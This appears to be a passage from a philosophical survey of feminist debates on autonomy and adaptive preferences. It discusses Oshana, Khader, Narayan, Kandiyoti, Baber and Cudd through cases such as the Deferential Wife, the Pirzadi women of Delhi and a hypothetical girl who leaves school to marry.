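On Marina Oshana's social theory, an autonomous person has actual power and authority over the important matters in her life. Oshana thinks the accounts above are wrong to look only at a person's psychology. If two women came to endorse being submissive housewives through the same thought process, the one whose society gave her no way out would be less autonomous. A newly released prisoner who wishes he were back in prison is still autonomous, provided that he is competent and his new circumstances leave him in charge of his life.

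Oshana says that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient." This argument does not require judging her values. But it is harder to defend if, as Garnett stipulates, she has money, friends and a fair divorce law, and her husband could not stop her from leaving. In that case, he decides where they live only because she lets him. Oshana's argument is much stronger for her other main example, a woman under the Taliban who cannot earn a living, keep custody of her children or travel without a male relative's permission.

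Critics say Oshana builds an egalitarian ideal of society into the definition of autonomy. Meyers adds that some people flourish by defying the norms around them, which would be hard to explain if severe constraint always took away their autonomy.

Garnett combines Oshana's interest in relationships with the procedural theorists' interest in psychology. In his view, a person defers in the relevant sense when she treats the fact that someone else wants something as a weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. A robber's victim does this while the gun is pointed at her, but the Deferential Wife does it without being held at gunpoint, and so puts herself under another person's rule.

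Deferring to an expert's judgment is different from obeying the expert. Suppose a patient discovers that her doctor has a grudge against her and wants her to take a harmful drug. If she defers to the doctor's expertise, she will take whatever the doctor judges best for her, not what the doctor wants her to take. Love also differs from obedience. A daughter may love her frail father but refuse to let him move in with her because he would be safer in a care home, whereas an obedient daughter would take him in simply because he asked.

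On this account, the Deferential Wife may have autonomously chosen a marriage that leaves her with less autonomy. That explains why people feel inclined both to call her autonomous and to deny it. The account also identifies a fault in how she relates to her husband without depending on a theory of her true self or a list of forbidden values.

### Khader's argument against social theories

Serene Khader, whose warnings about steps 1 and 3 came up earlier, thinks that feminists should not adopt theories like Oshana's. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, directs her argument at "socially constitutive" theories, which make social conditions better than those oppressed people actually have a part of autonomy itself. Westlund is not a target, because her requirement concerns a person's own disposition. The part of the argument about paternalism runs roughly as follows:

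1. Feminists should judge a theory of autonomy partly by what would happen if people used it in the unjust world that exists.
2. Socially constitutive theories make fair social conditions a part of autonomy.
3. Oppressed people lack those conditions simply because they are oppressed.
4. So on these theories they are, in at least one respect, less autonomous than the people who dominate them.
5. Autonomy is the usual reason for not overriding people's decisions for their own good.
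6. So oppressed people have a weaker claim to run their own lives than the people who dominate them.
7. Acting on that conclusion would tend to make oppression worse.
8. So feminists should reject these theories.

The argument applies to many more people than the Deferential Wife. On a strong substantive theory like Stoljar's, only those who act on oppressive norms lose autonomy. On a socially constitutive theory, a woman who recognizes that all these norms are oppressive and campaigns against them also loses some autonomy, because she still lives among them. Uma Narayan avoids the problem by counting any normal adult as autonomous unless she has a serious impairment or someone coerces her.

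Khader's second argument concerns autonomy as an ideal of character. Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and keeps most of her objections to herself, because colleagues then find her competent rather than hostile. If autonomy means having the opportunities that count in her society, such as promotion, then by that ideal she should keep doing this, and the ideal reinforces the expectations she is meeting. If autonomy means equal standing, she should act as though the expectations did not exist, and doing so loses her cases and promotions. This argument seems weaker than the first, because a defender can reply that the theory describes what Lydia is owed and leaves open how she should behave until she gets it.

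Khader also worries that if opportunities and self-direction are parts of the same good, a gain in one can appear to make up for a loss in the other. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy her beauty routine and a reformer finds a way to end it. The reformer could record an increase in Lydia's autonomy and never notice that she has lost something she cared about.

### Judging autonomy without permitting interference

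Oshana has answered that circumstances, not concepts, limit oppressed people. Khader replies that when several definitions are reasonable, their likely effects are a reason to choose one over another. Stoljar, in later work that emphasises options more than content, answers that women need the freedom to depart from oppressive norms, but that nobody has to force them to use it. Khader points out that officials can sometimes secure an option only by coercion. The feminist philosopher Clare Chambers, for example, has defended a ban on breast implants partly because women would find it easier to ignore an expectation that nobody could meet by having surgery.

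Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into self-determination, which includes having opportunities; self-governance, which consists of skills; and self-authorization, which is regarding oneself as entitled to decide. A reformer can then say that a woman lacks opportunities without implying that she cannot think for herself. Khader agrees that this separates self-determination from self-governance, but asks why self-governance should take priority when the two conflict. If it always does, she suspects that self-governance is the real core of autonomy.

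Daventry replies most directly, by rejecting the move from step 4 to step 6. Having the authority to govern oneself is different from succeeding at it, and plausibly requires less. The mere capacity for self-government may be enough. A forty-year-old who lets his mother choose his job and his flat is not running his own life, but that gives nobody the right to run it for him. Similarly, a court could agree with Oshana about the Deferential Wife and still have no right to stop her from giving her savings to her husband.

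Daventry uses the distinction against a broader complaint, that it is disrespectful to call oppressed people non-autonomous. People usually judge a moral theory by whether it is correct, not by whether it is disrespectful to those it classes as immoral. Friedman's version of the complaint is more modest. If two theories are about equally convincing, she would choose the content-neutral one because it encourages respect for more people.

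The distinction between authority and success refutes the claim that these theories logically permit interference, and Khader concedes that versions like Mackenzie's do not require it. The remaining objection is that people will draw the inference anyway. Khader quotes the editors of a 2018 collection, who report that some readers of relational theories conclude that women's "bad" choices do not merit respect. Oshana thinks that strong paternalism is sometimes needed to preserve a competent person's autonomy. This is weak evidence about what officials would do, but it is reason enough to choose words carefully. An official who says that a woman has no income and no legal way to leave describes the problem more usefully than one who says that she is not autonomous, and gives nobody an excuse to ignore her.

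Knowing whether a preference is autonomous also doesn't settle step 2, on whether the preference is good evidence of what benefits the person. The Deferential Wife might autonomously choose a life that is bad for her. She might also move to the new city purely out of obedience and turn out to love it there.

| Theory | Is the Deferential Wife autonomous? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | She wholeheartedly wants to be moved by her wish to please her husband |
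| Dworkin | Yes, if nobody manipulated her reflection | She can ask whether she identifies with her deference, and change it |
| Christman | Yes, unless its history would repel her | She would not feel alienated from her deference on learning how it developed |
| Friedman | Yes, but to a lower degree | Service expresses her deepest commitments, though it rests on norms that devalue autonomy |
| Meyers | Only partly | She seems to lack practice in working out what she wants |
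| Stoljar's early theory | No | She acts on a false and oppressive norm about women |
| Hill | No | She fails to respect herself as a moral equal |
| Babbitt | No | Servility defines her sense of who she is |
| Benson | No, if she doubts her own worth | She does not see herself as fit to direct her own conduct |
| Westlund | Probably not | She relies on her husband's reasons when someone challenges her |
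| Oshana | No | Her husband has the actual say over important parts of her life |
| Garnett | Her choice may be, but her life is less so | She treats whatever her husband wants as a weighty reason to do it |

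## Feminist objections to overriding women's stated preferences

In Garnett's version of the story, nobody threatens the Deferential Wife and she could leave her husband without losing much. Few women who accept unequal arrangements are so free. Many feminists therefore object that outsiders often mistake a woman's reasonable choice among bad options for a damaged preference. If they are right, step 1 of the four-step argument fails in many of the cases people use to illustrate it, because the woman's circumstances have limited her options without changing what she wants.

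Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes two imaginary figures that distort discussions of women in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows her culture's customs only because she is forced to, while the "dupe of patriarchy" follows them because she believes in all of them. Observers who imagine prisoners assume that other women feel exactly as they would, and those who imagine dupes assume that the women have no complaints. Narayan thinks most women fit neither description, and she uses a community in Delhi as her main example.

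### The Pirzadi women

The Pirzadi women belong to the families who look after the shrine of Nizamuddin Auliya, a Sufi saint, and live on the cash that pilgrims give. The women live in purdah, or relative seclusion, and wear a burqa when they go out. The men control the shrine's income and even buy the food, according to *Trapped in the darkness of purdah*, The Daily Star's review of Patricia Jeffery's study of the community, *Frogs in a Well*. The women seldom visit the shrine, and when they do, they go at dusk or at night so that pilgrims will not see them. Islamic law entitles them to a share of the family's property, but they usually give it to their brothers, and the community looks down on women who refuse.

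These women know the drawbacks of their way of life. They told researchers that the burqa makes them giddy and faint in hot weather, and that they can't see properly in it and trip into drains. Many joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They also recognize that seclusion has limited their schooling, kept them from shopping and visiting relatives, and left them ignorant of much that happens nearby, which is why they call themselves frogs in a well.

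The women also say they gain from wearing the burqa. For many, it is part of who they are, and going out without it would be more uncomfortable than wearing it in the heat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say it shows their modesty and their superior standing among Muslim women. A woman in a hurry can also wear it over her old housework clothes. She can tell her husband she is going to the bazaar and go to the cinema with a friend instead, and he won't recognize her even if he passes her in the street.

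A Pirzadi woman who refused to veil would risk her reputation and the approval of her family's elders. She might also endanger the family's income, which she has no wage to replace. Khader, who discusses the same case, says the shrine's appeal to pilgrims depends on the visible purity of the women.

Narayan describes the woman as choosing a "bundle of elements". She wants some parts and dislikes others, but she lacks the power to separate them. Most people make choices of this kind, for example when they accept a long commute to live near their parents. Narayan asks feminists to notice both that the custom limits the woman's choices and that she is still choosing.

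The case is strong evidence that women can follow a restrictive custom and still see what is wrong with it, but it is weaker evidence about how they came to value the custom. A woman may feel exposed without a burqa because she has worn one since girlhood, and the trip to the cinema is an advantage only because her husband would presumably object to it.

### Bargaining with patriarchy

Narayan borrows the idea of "bargaining with patriarchy" from the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti. In *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, Kandiyoti (1988) describes a patriarchal bargain as the set of rules that governs relations between men and women in a particular society. Both sides go along with the rules but can contest and renegotiate them. She admits that the word "bargain" suggests a deal between equals, and says that women usually bargain from a weaker position.

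How women bargain depends on the rules they live under. In Gambia, women had traditionally grown rice in tidal swamps, but a development project gave irrigated land and credit only to men. By custom, wives did not owe their husbands free work on the new fields, so a man who wanted his wife's labour had to pay her wages or lend her an irrigated plot. In the rainy season, he also had to wait for days when she was not working in her own swamp fields.

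Women have fewer ways to resist under what Kandiyoti calls classic patriarchy, which she finds in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East, and South and East Asia. A girl marries young and moves into a household headed by her husband's father, where she must obey the men and her mother-in-law. If she has sons, she will one day have authority over their wives, and her sons will support her in old age. Until then, she is submissive and proper and expects protection in return. This may explain why Pirzadi women give up their inheritance. Kandiyoti says a woman who claims her share in such a community is likely to lose the goodwill of her brothers, who are her only recourse if her husband mistreats or divorces her.

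The theory also explains why women sometimes resist changes meant to help them. Suppose a woman has obeyed her mother-in-law for twenty years and is about to gain a daughter-in-law. If young couples now set up their own homes, she will never receive the benefit she expected in return. Kandiyoti cites Margery Wolf's research on suicide among Chinese women. The rate had been highest among young women, especially new brides, but from the 1930s it rose sharply among women over 45. Wolf connected the change to sons' new freedom to choose their own wives, which took away the older women's power. The figures fit her explanation but don't prove it, because those decades brought many other upheavals.

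Women may even follow the old rules more strictly as the system breaks down. When poverty forces a woman to work outside the home, she may start to veil, or veil more fully, to show that she still deserves protection. An observer who saw only the veil could easily mistake this for growing devotion to the custom.

Kandiyoti says that these bargains also shape women's unconscious sense of themselves, because girls grow up with them. She adds that a bride's expectation of later power encourages her to internalize the system thoroughly. So a woman can calculate and bargain under rules that have already influenced what she wants.

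### Choosing the best available option

The philosopher H. E. Baber argues that most of the women described in the literature on adaptive preferences have not adapted their preferences. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) says that when a woman picks the least bad option she can get, her choice does not show that she prefers it to options she can't get.

To see the mistake, imagine two women in a community like the Pirzadi, Farida and Nasreen. Each ranks three options from best to worst.

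| Option | Available? | Farida's ranking | Nasreen's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go out unveiled and keep her family's approval | No | 1st | 2nd |
| Go out veiled and keep her family's approval | Yes | 2nd | 1st |
| Go out unveiled and lose her family's approval | Yes | 3rd | 3rd |

Both women veil because they rank veiling above losing their families' approval. An observer can infer from their behaviour how they compare the second and third options, but not how they rank the first. An observer who concludes that Farida likes the veil is treating her choice between the two available options as a ranking of all three.

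Baber applies this to Jayamma, who would have gladly taken a better job, and to Vasanti, who left her violent husband once she learned that her family would take her back. Baber thinks Jayamma was sensible not to complain, because people reasonably judge their own prospects by what happens to others in their position, and other women at the kiln did not get promoted.

Baber goes further and says that even the fox in the fable never changed his preferences. On her definition, a person prefers one thing to another if she would choose it after careful thought with all the relevant information. The fox would have jumped for the grapes at any time if he could have reached them, so he preferred them even after he stopped craving them, and getting them would still have made him better off. A utilitarian who uses this definition can therefore recommend clean water for villagers who have never complained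 about their wells.

This answers Elster's objection to utilitarianism in many cases, but it does less to protect women's stated preferences. If a preference is what someone would choose with full information, she can be wrong about her own preferences, and Baber accepts this. A planner could then tell Nasreen that she doesn't really prefer to veil and would see this if she knew more about other ways of life. Baber defends women against the charge of irrationality, but her theory still allows outsiders to doubt what they say they want.

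The table also shows that Baber's inference can go wrong in the other direction. Nasreen's veiling doesn't prove that she likes the veil or that she would give it up if she could do so without penalty. Baber can safely assume that people want clean water, since hardly anyone prefers dirty water, but an interviewer would have to ask Nasreen whether she wants to veil.

Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change under constraint. Her example is the 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, in which hostages became attached to their captors. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. The hostages turned down help when officials offered it, whereas the women in Nussbaum's stories took better options once they believed the options were real. This is a sensible test of whether someone's preferences have changed, but Baber weakens it by adding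 that people may hold back because past disappointments have made them sceptical. On this account, a woman who accepts an offer wanted it all along, and a woman who refuses may only doubt that it is real, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence of adaptation.

### Narayan's minimal test of autonomy

Narayan proposes only a minimal test for decisions about state coercion. The person must be a normal adult without a serious impairment, and nobody can be literally coercing her. She can pass even if she is under heavy social pressure or has only one option that she finds morally acceptable. A Pirzadi woman who veils to keep her family's approval passes, but a woman whose husband threatens to beat her if she goes out uncovered does not.

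Narayan has a political reason for setting such a low standard for autonomy. Like Khader, she worries that demanding theories of autonomy leave liberals with no reason to respect oppressed women's choices. A government could then reduce these women's actual liberty in the name of their potential autonomy. She also points out that autonomy is hard to measure, and that women who follow the same custom differ in how much pressure they face and how much the custom means to them, yet a ban would treat them all alike.

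She asks readers to imagine a similar policy in the United States, in which police chase women who wear makeup, threaten them with arrest and manhandle them while they scrub their faces. She finds it hard to see why a law against veiling would be less patriarchal than a law that requires it. She objects only to coercion. She supports laws that protect women from people who force them to follow a custom, and policies that give women education, jobs and secure rights.

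As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a test overlooks the more complicated ways gender norms affect people. The Deferential Wife would pass it even if she had never learned to form wishes of her own. That is a serious fault in a theory of autonomy, but a much smaller one in a rule about when the police may intervene. A therapist or a friend could still use a more demanding theory to decide what to ask her.

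### Three mistakes outsiders make

Serene Khader thinks that some people have harmful adaptive preferences and that public institutions should try to help them. But in her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she warns that three mistakes, discussed under steps 1 and 3 of the four-step argument, lead outsiders to find such preferences where there are none. The philosopher Ann Cudd, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, found the list of mistakes very illuminating, although she disagrees with Khader about what an adaptive preference is.

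The first mistake is "psychologizing the structural", or blaming a person's mind for a problem in her circumstances. Khader's *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* gives the example of a claim that teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa have trouble finishing school because they can't negotiate or make decisions about their lives. If a girl left because her parents could not pay the fees, a course in self-confidence would not get her back into the classroom, and its designers might misread her continued absence as a sign that she still lacked confidence.

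The second mistake, misidentifying trade-offs, comes from treating flourishing as a single quantity. Khader's example is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband although she may catch HIV. She fears that if she angers him, she will lose her income and her physical safety, but a health worker might think that she doesn't care about her health or can't stand up for herself. Cudd finds the example odd, because safety may be the most urgent part of flourishing here. In Cudd's view, the woman accepts the risk of dying later from HIV to avoid starvation or assault now. On either description, she doesn't need information about condoms, but an income of her own might let her refuse.

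*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* gives a harsher example. A mother who cannot feed her ten-year-old daughter marries her off to a man with a steady income. She knows the harm that child marriage does and doesn't think it is good. The paper argues that a forced choice like this should not count as an adaptive preference, because the mother is neither irrational nor uninformed. Classifying it as one risks testimonial injustice, which is giving a person's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice. This seems right about the mother, but it does not settle what to do about the wedding. An official who stops it does so to protect the child, not for the mother's own good. But the girl may end up worse off if nobody then feeds her.

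The women's mosque movement in Egypt illustrates the third mistake, confusing difference with deprivation. Herr discusses it in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, using the anthropologist Saba Mahmood's fieldwork. The women in the movement try to develop modesty, patience in hardship and fear of God. They regard these virtues as part of becoming better people, though a Western feminist may see training in submission. Men are supposed to cultivate modesty and fear of God too. The movement has also let women hold public meetings in mosques for the first time in Egypt's history, and women without formal religious training have become teachers in it.

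An outsider can also make the opposite mistake and overlook deprivation in an unfamiliar life. The women are allowed to teach only other women, and only men deliver sermons and lead prayers. An outsider who recognizes what the women value still has to ask whether any of them would like to preach.

### What overriding can cost

Even when an outsider is right that a custom is oppressive, overriding the women who follow it can hurt them. Khader says that feminists, whatever they think about non-interference as a principle, should be wary of paternalism mainly because it can make oppressed people's lives worse.

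The most direct harm from overriding women's preferences is to their livelihoods. Narayan says that women can have "real stakes" in an unjust arrangement because they depend on it for money, safety or respect and nothing is likely to replace it soon. If the government closed the Pirzadi shrine to free the women from purdah, they would first lose their household income and might never replace it. Women can also lose the protection that one restrictive practice gives them against another form of oppression. A disabled woman may use makeup and fashion to resist the assumption that disabled people are not sexual. A ban on beauty practices might reduce sexism for women in general but make her more invisible.

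Overriding women's stated preferences can also strengthen the prejudice that helped to justify it. A government that bans a beauty treatment for women's own good implies that women are too foolish or too preoccupied with trivial things to decide for themselves. The law will encourage people who already think that women need men to make decisions for them.

The loss of information seems to be the most neglected harm. Suppose officials in Delhi propose to ban the burqa and some Pirzadi women protest. If the officials dismiss the protest as a symptom of oppression, they will not learn what the women know from experience, that pilgrims' donations depend on the women's reputation, and so they will not plan to replace the money. Khader adds that women are less likely to support reforms that place heavy burdens on them, so a reformer who ignores their objections may also lose their help. She argues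 that reformers usually have several ways to reach the same goal and need to know how each would burden the people affected. She does not claim that every burden is a reason to abandon a reform.

These harms count against step 4 even if the first three steps hold. They don't rule out every intervention, since a woman facing immediate violence may have much more to lose if nobody acts.

### Deformed desires

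Cudd and others reply that oppression does change what some people want. In a 2006 book, Cudd calls desires deformed when "the oppressed come to desire that which is oppressive to them". Oppressed people with such desires turn away from goods, and even necessities, that they would have wanted in fairer conditions.

Two women from earlier examples show the difference. Lydia, the lawyer, straightens her hair because her colleagues then treat her as competent. Benson's college student straightens or curls hers because she feels bad about herself without "the right look". If everyone stopped judging women by their looks, Lydia could give up straightening her hair the next day, unless she had come to enjoy the routine. The student would probably go on, because she has come to measure her own worth by her appearance. Bargaining explains Lydia's choice well, but the student doesn't seem to be getting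 much in return. Narayan suggests that people may see their position more clearly when oppression is blatant than when it is subtle. If so, this student, who has friends and good marks, may be more likely to have a deformed desire than a Pirzadi woman who complains about her burqa every summer.

Babbitt's point that full information might not cure the Deferential Wife's servility is also a problem for theories like Baber's. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), Anita Superson makes a similar point about slavish desires in general. She proposes an addition to full-information tests, inspired by Kant, on which such a desire is irrational for anyone who appreciates her own equal worth. This deals with a woman who thinks she matters less than her husband. Its implications are less clear for the Deferential Wife, who says that women are men's equals and wants to serve anyway.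 Superson would need to show that the wife's way of life conflicts with the equality she professes.

In her review, Cudd also argues that Khader draws a conclusion about people's minds from premises about how to treat them. It may be wrong to tell people to abandon parts of their culture, but it doesn't follow that their preferences are autonomous. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats respect for women as evidence that their preferences are not adaptive. Cudd also asks why Khader would call a preference adaptive if it is a reasonable response to bad options. Narayan and Baber could agree with her that the fault in such a case lies in the conditions of choice, not in the preference.

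Cudd also suggests looking at how a preference affects people other than the person who holds it. Under classic patriarchy, a mother-in-law has an interest in keeping her son's wife obedient and in discouraging affection between the couple. Her preference may be a sensible response to her own position, but it helps keep the younger woman subordinate. A reformer who protects the daughter-in-law is not being paternalistic towards the mother-in-law, and need not show that the older woman's desires are deformed.

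Survey answers about wife-beating are harder to assign to either side. Between 2003 and 2013, the share of Nigerian women who said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% to 21%, and in Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Baber thinks that many of the women who said yes were reporting the local rules, as some women in Bangladesh were, and had never heard of a place with different ones. Education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of saying no, which fits Baber's view that women's answers change when they learn how other people live. But a woman who cannot imagine a rule against wife-beating closely resembles the women Sen and Nussbaum worry about, who expect little because they have never seen anything better. Baber calls this ignorance, while Sen and Nussbaum call it adaptation, but all three would expect her to answer differently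 once she knew more.

Some women may both bargain and adapt. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) considers women who have small loans and some income of their own but pretend to be subordinate to men to keep the respect that obedient wives receive. The paper argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber satisfactorily explains these women's behaviour, because a life of pretence blurs the line between a rational choice and a rationalization. Baber's account seems adequate for a woman who has just begun to pretend, since she gets both the loan and the respect. It fits less well if, after many years, she no longer knows which of her opinions are part of the act.

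The same uncertainty applies to the Pirzadi women who told Jeffery that they did not need inheritance rights because their lives were already comfortable. As The Daily Star's reviewer observes, their comfort depends entirely on the goodwill of men. A woman who says this may have worked out that her brothers' support is worth more to her than a share of the property. Or she may have decided that she never wanted what she could not safely claim. An interviewer could ask whether she would take her share if her brothers promised not to mind.

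## Defining adaptive preferences by their harm to the person

Asking a Pirzadi woman whether she would claim her inheritance if her brothers didn't mind is a way of finding out how far her preference depends on her circumstances. Serene Khader makes a question of this kind part of the definition of an adaptive preference. In her 2011 book, a preference is adaptive if:

1. it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, which means living at least minimally well by a standard that does not depend only on what the person wants;
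2. the person formed it under conditions that are not conducive to basic flourishing; and
3. observers believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

For Elster, a preference is adaptive if someone stops wanting what they can't reach, as the fox did. Khader adds that the preference must be bad for the person. She also avoids saying that bad conditions caused it, because that would suggest that people with such preferences are merely victims.

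| Person | Conflicts with basic flourishing? | Formed in bad conditions? | Likely to change? | Adaptive, for Khader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runner who takes up choral singing after her knee gives out | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| A well-paid banker who works until he is ill | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| A woman from a poor family who ruins her health by religious fasting, and would do the same if she were rich | Yes | Yes | No | No |
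| The women in Andhra Pradesh who did not think of themselves as malnourished | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definition lets step 2 of the four-step argument separate harmful adaptations from harmless ones like the runner's, which it couldn't do before. But it also changes the order of the argument. On Elster's account, an observer could first establish that a preference was adaptive and then ask what it showed about the person's good. On Khader's, the observer needs good evidence that the preference is bad for the person before calling it adaptive, so nobody can then use the label as a reason to think that she is wrong about her own good.

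### Why Khader leaves out irrationality and autonomy

Elster thought that adaptation was irrational, happened without the person's awareness and lowered her opinion of what she couldn't have. Khader's definition requires none of this. Suppose Esther, who is eighteen and lives in a poor town, leaves school to marry a man her parents have found. Khader discusses a similar girl, who wouldn't find a decent job even if she finished school but can get some economic security by marrying. The girl may dream of a career and still decide that holding out for one would mean losing too much. She knows what she is giving up and why, yet she will end up with less schooling and depend on her husband for money.

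Khader also refuses to define adaptive preferences as non-autonomous. Khader (2009) sees the appeal of a procedural test, since an official could use it to identify adaptive preferences without judging anyone's way of life. But she argues that such tests pick out the wrong preferences and give public institutions poor guidance.

Her later essay illustrates the first problem with a girl who grows up believing that women should not earn money and a boy who grows up believing that he should earn it because he is a boy. Both have absorbed a norm from the people around them. If that takes away autonomy, neither of them is autonomous. Something is wrong in the girl's case, but it is strange to say that she is less autonomous than the boy.

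A charity that decides Esther is not autonomous has less reason to ask her why she is leaving school. It may try to correct her thinking when the problem is that the town has no jobs. If the charity's theory of autonomy also requires particular values, the charity may encourage her to abandon the ones she grew up with, which Khader finds morally objectionable.

Cudd objects that Khader draws a conclusion about people's minds from premises about how to treat them. This objection applies to this last argument but not to the example of the boy and the girl, which concerns what the word "autonomous" applies to. Khader doesn't need to show that Esther is autonomous. She can define adaptive preferences by their harm as long as some people who have them are autonomous, or as long as a charity can help without deciding whether they are.

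Khader also argues that deprived people fail to want what is good for them only in some areas of their lives. Esther might accept less schooling than her brothers but bargain hard over whom she marries, and someone who wanted to help her could build on her willingness to bargain.

### From suspicion to a joint plan

Khader calls her procedure for responding to such preferences "deliberative perfectionism." It is perfectionist because public institutions try to promote better lives, and deliberative because they work out what "better" means with the people concerned.

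The procedure starts with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing. It covers broad goods such as health and education, but leaves open how much of each a person needs and in what form. People can accept this idea for different reasons. A devout farmer and a secular nurse may agree that children should not go hungry but disagree about why.

Suppose a charity supports the school in Esther's town, and its staff notice that she and several classmates are leaving in their final year to marry. Education is part of flourishing on almost any view, so the staff suspect the girls have adaptive preferences. This is still only a suspicion, because the staff may have misread a lack of money as a lack of confidence, a painful trade-off as indifference, or an unfamiliar good life as a bad one.

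They then talk to the girls. Khader says a girl may leave school because of violence there, a lack of opportunities afterwards or a wish to escape controlling parents. A charity that guesses her reason wrong could push her back into a violent classroom. Esther says she liked school, but her cousin finished two years ago and still has no job, whereas the man Esther is marrying owns a shop. She adds that a married woman shouldn't earn money anyway.

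The staff had planned workshops to raise the girls' ambitions, but they now see that Esther's ambitions were never the problem. Marrying is a sensible response to the lack of jobs, and only her belief that wives should not earn looks like something she might reconsider. The staff also rethink what she needs, because they had assumed that she must choose between marriage and school, and Esther asks why the school can't teach wives.

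Finally, they choose a response together. Khader holds that when a harmful preference is also a rational response to bad conditions, interveners should change only the conditions. Esther and the staff persuade the school to keep places for married students, and the charity pays for apprenticeships at a nearby clinic. It keeps its small loans open to girls who have left, since Khader warns that shutting them out causes real harm. It doesn't try to stop the wedding. Khader thinks removing the option of early marriage may only make sense if a realistic alternative replaces it and the girl herself sees that alternative as realistic. As for wives earning money, the staff introduce Esther to some married women who do and leave her to think about it.

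*Adaptive preferences in medicine* similarly proposes looking at how a patient's outlook and surroundings shaped each other long before she met a doctor, rather than evaluating her preference in isolation.

The charity may not have found an adaptive preference at all. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* would say that Esther's decision to marry was not one, because it was neither irrational nor uninformed, and that forced trade-offs call for a different kind of help. Khader gives the same practical advice, telling interveners to leave rational preferences alone and change the conditions. The dispute is therefore mostly about terminology, but a charity told that Esther has an "adaptive preference" is more likely to book the workshops.

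### Whether anyone can test the prediction

If Esther takes the apprenticeship, the staff will feel they were right that she might change her mind. If she turns it down, she may prefer to stay at home, and then her preference was never adaptive on Khader's definition. But the staff could say that the pay was too low, or that she needed more time. Since the definition requires only that she *might* change her mind, no refusal can prove them wrong. The definition also refers to what observers believe, so two charities with different expectations could classify Esther differently and both be correct.

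Khader avoids the second problem in a 2012 article, where a preference can count as adaptive if it would disappear once the person knew the facts or had better conditions. This claim is about Esther rather than her observers, but it is no easier to check. The charity could at least decide in advance what answer it will accept. It might keep the apprenticeship open for two years at a decent wage, then take a refusal at face value. A change of mind would also be ambiguous, since the new job may shape what Esther wants just as the old conditions did. The same difficulty arises with Elster's farm labourer, who came to prefer the city after moving there.

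It is also unclear why the prediction matters. If it is bad for Esther to have no income of her own, it is presumably still bad when she chooses this despite having good alternatives. Khader says that a preference that lasts in good conditions is really the person's own. This idea is attractive, and it explains why the fasting woman in the table doesn't have an adaptive preference. But it sounds very much like an appeal to autonomy, which Khader wanted to avoid.

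### Whose idea of flourishing

Lemay (2020), in *Erreur de diagnostic*, asks whether philosophers can keep discussing adaptive preferences without imperialism. Imperialism here means talk of "saving" non-Western women from their traditions that adds to Western cultural dominance. The anthropologists Saba Mahmood and Lila Abu-Lughod question the political project behind such discussions. Lemay reads them as treating universal standards as imperialist in themselves, so that even a very vague idea of flourishing would be an unfair place to start. Lemay resists this conclusion and defends a weak universalism. Khader answers that her minimal idea of flourishing does not belong to any one culture, and that respectful discussion can find common ground.

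The vagueness protects Khader at the start, but less so later. Esther's parents may agree that education matters and still think eleven years is plenty. The more precise the idea becomes, the fewer people will accept it, and it has to be fairly precise before anyone can find fault with a particular girl's decision. Khader relies on conversation to supply the detail. But the charity raised the subject and pays for the apprenticeships, so Esther may be tempted to tell the staff what they want to hear.

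Outsiders can check their judgments by applying the same standard to their own society. Lemay suggests that a Western woman who risks her health with cosmetic surgery to meet a patriarchal ideal of beauty could have an adaptive preference, as could an Asian woman who eats less because she thinks she deserves less food than her husband. The second example comes from Sen, and the economist Bina Agarwal has questioned it. Lemay also quotes Narayan's complaint that Western feminists exaggerate how constrained women are in other cultures and how much choice they have in their own. If the charity's staff would never question a colleague's surgery, they should ask why they are questioning Esther's marriage.

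Khader admits that her approach has trouble with people who, even after discussion, do not want to flourish. A charity must then either leave them alone or act on a standard they have considered and rejected.

### Values that people will not discuss

Khader's procedure depends on people being willing to discuss what they value. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) broadly supports her approach but argues that discussion can itself do harm. It proposes replacing the word "preferences" with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". Esther, for example, believes that nobody will hire her, chooses to marry, desires a career, and values being a wife who doesn't earn. News of a vacancy could correct her belief, and a job offer could change her choice. But her sense of who she is depends on her values, so an attempt to change them is likely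 to leave her in conflict with herself, distressed and less able to act.

Some values are sacred, which here means that a community treats them as infinitely important. Even weighing a sacred value against something else violates it, much as a parent would be wrong even to consider a price for a child. Suppose Esther's family sealed the match with a vow before God. If a staff member asks how much a job would have to pay for her to break the vow, she will probably be insulted, and she may stop talking to the charity. More conversation won't help, because the conversation itself offended her.

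The article concludes that interveners should count this damage when deciding whether and how to act. This gives sacred values a great deal of weight but not a veto, which seems right, since the people who benefit most from a custom may be the first to call it sacred. The charity may also find that a family that refuses to discuss whether to keep the vow is happy to discuss whether the vow stops a wife from finishing school.

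### Terlazzo's test of a person's options

Rosa Terlazzo, who criticized Nussbaum's use of adaptive preferences, keeps autonomy in her account but traces the defect to a person's options. Roughly, a preference is autonomous if it has survived reflection while the person had better alternatives. The alternatives must be genuinely valuable, and she must recognize them and be able to imagine choosing them. Terlazzo calls the account indirectly substantive because somebody has to judge which alternatives are valuable, but the preference itself can be for anything.

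Suppose that Ruth, a doctor's daughter, turns down a university place after careful thought and, like Esther, marries a shopkeeper at eighteen. Ruth's preference is autonomous, and Esther's is less so. Terlazzo can therefore say that Esther's circumstances have wronged her without saying that anything is wrong with marrying young. It is also much easier to find out whether Esther has ever had Ruth's choices, as Terlazzo asks, than whether she would keep her preference if she had them, as Khader asks.

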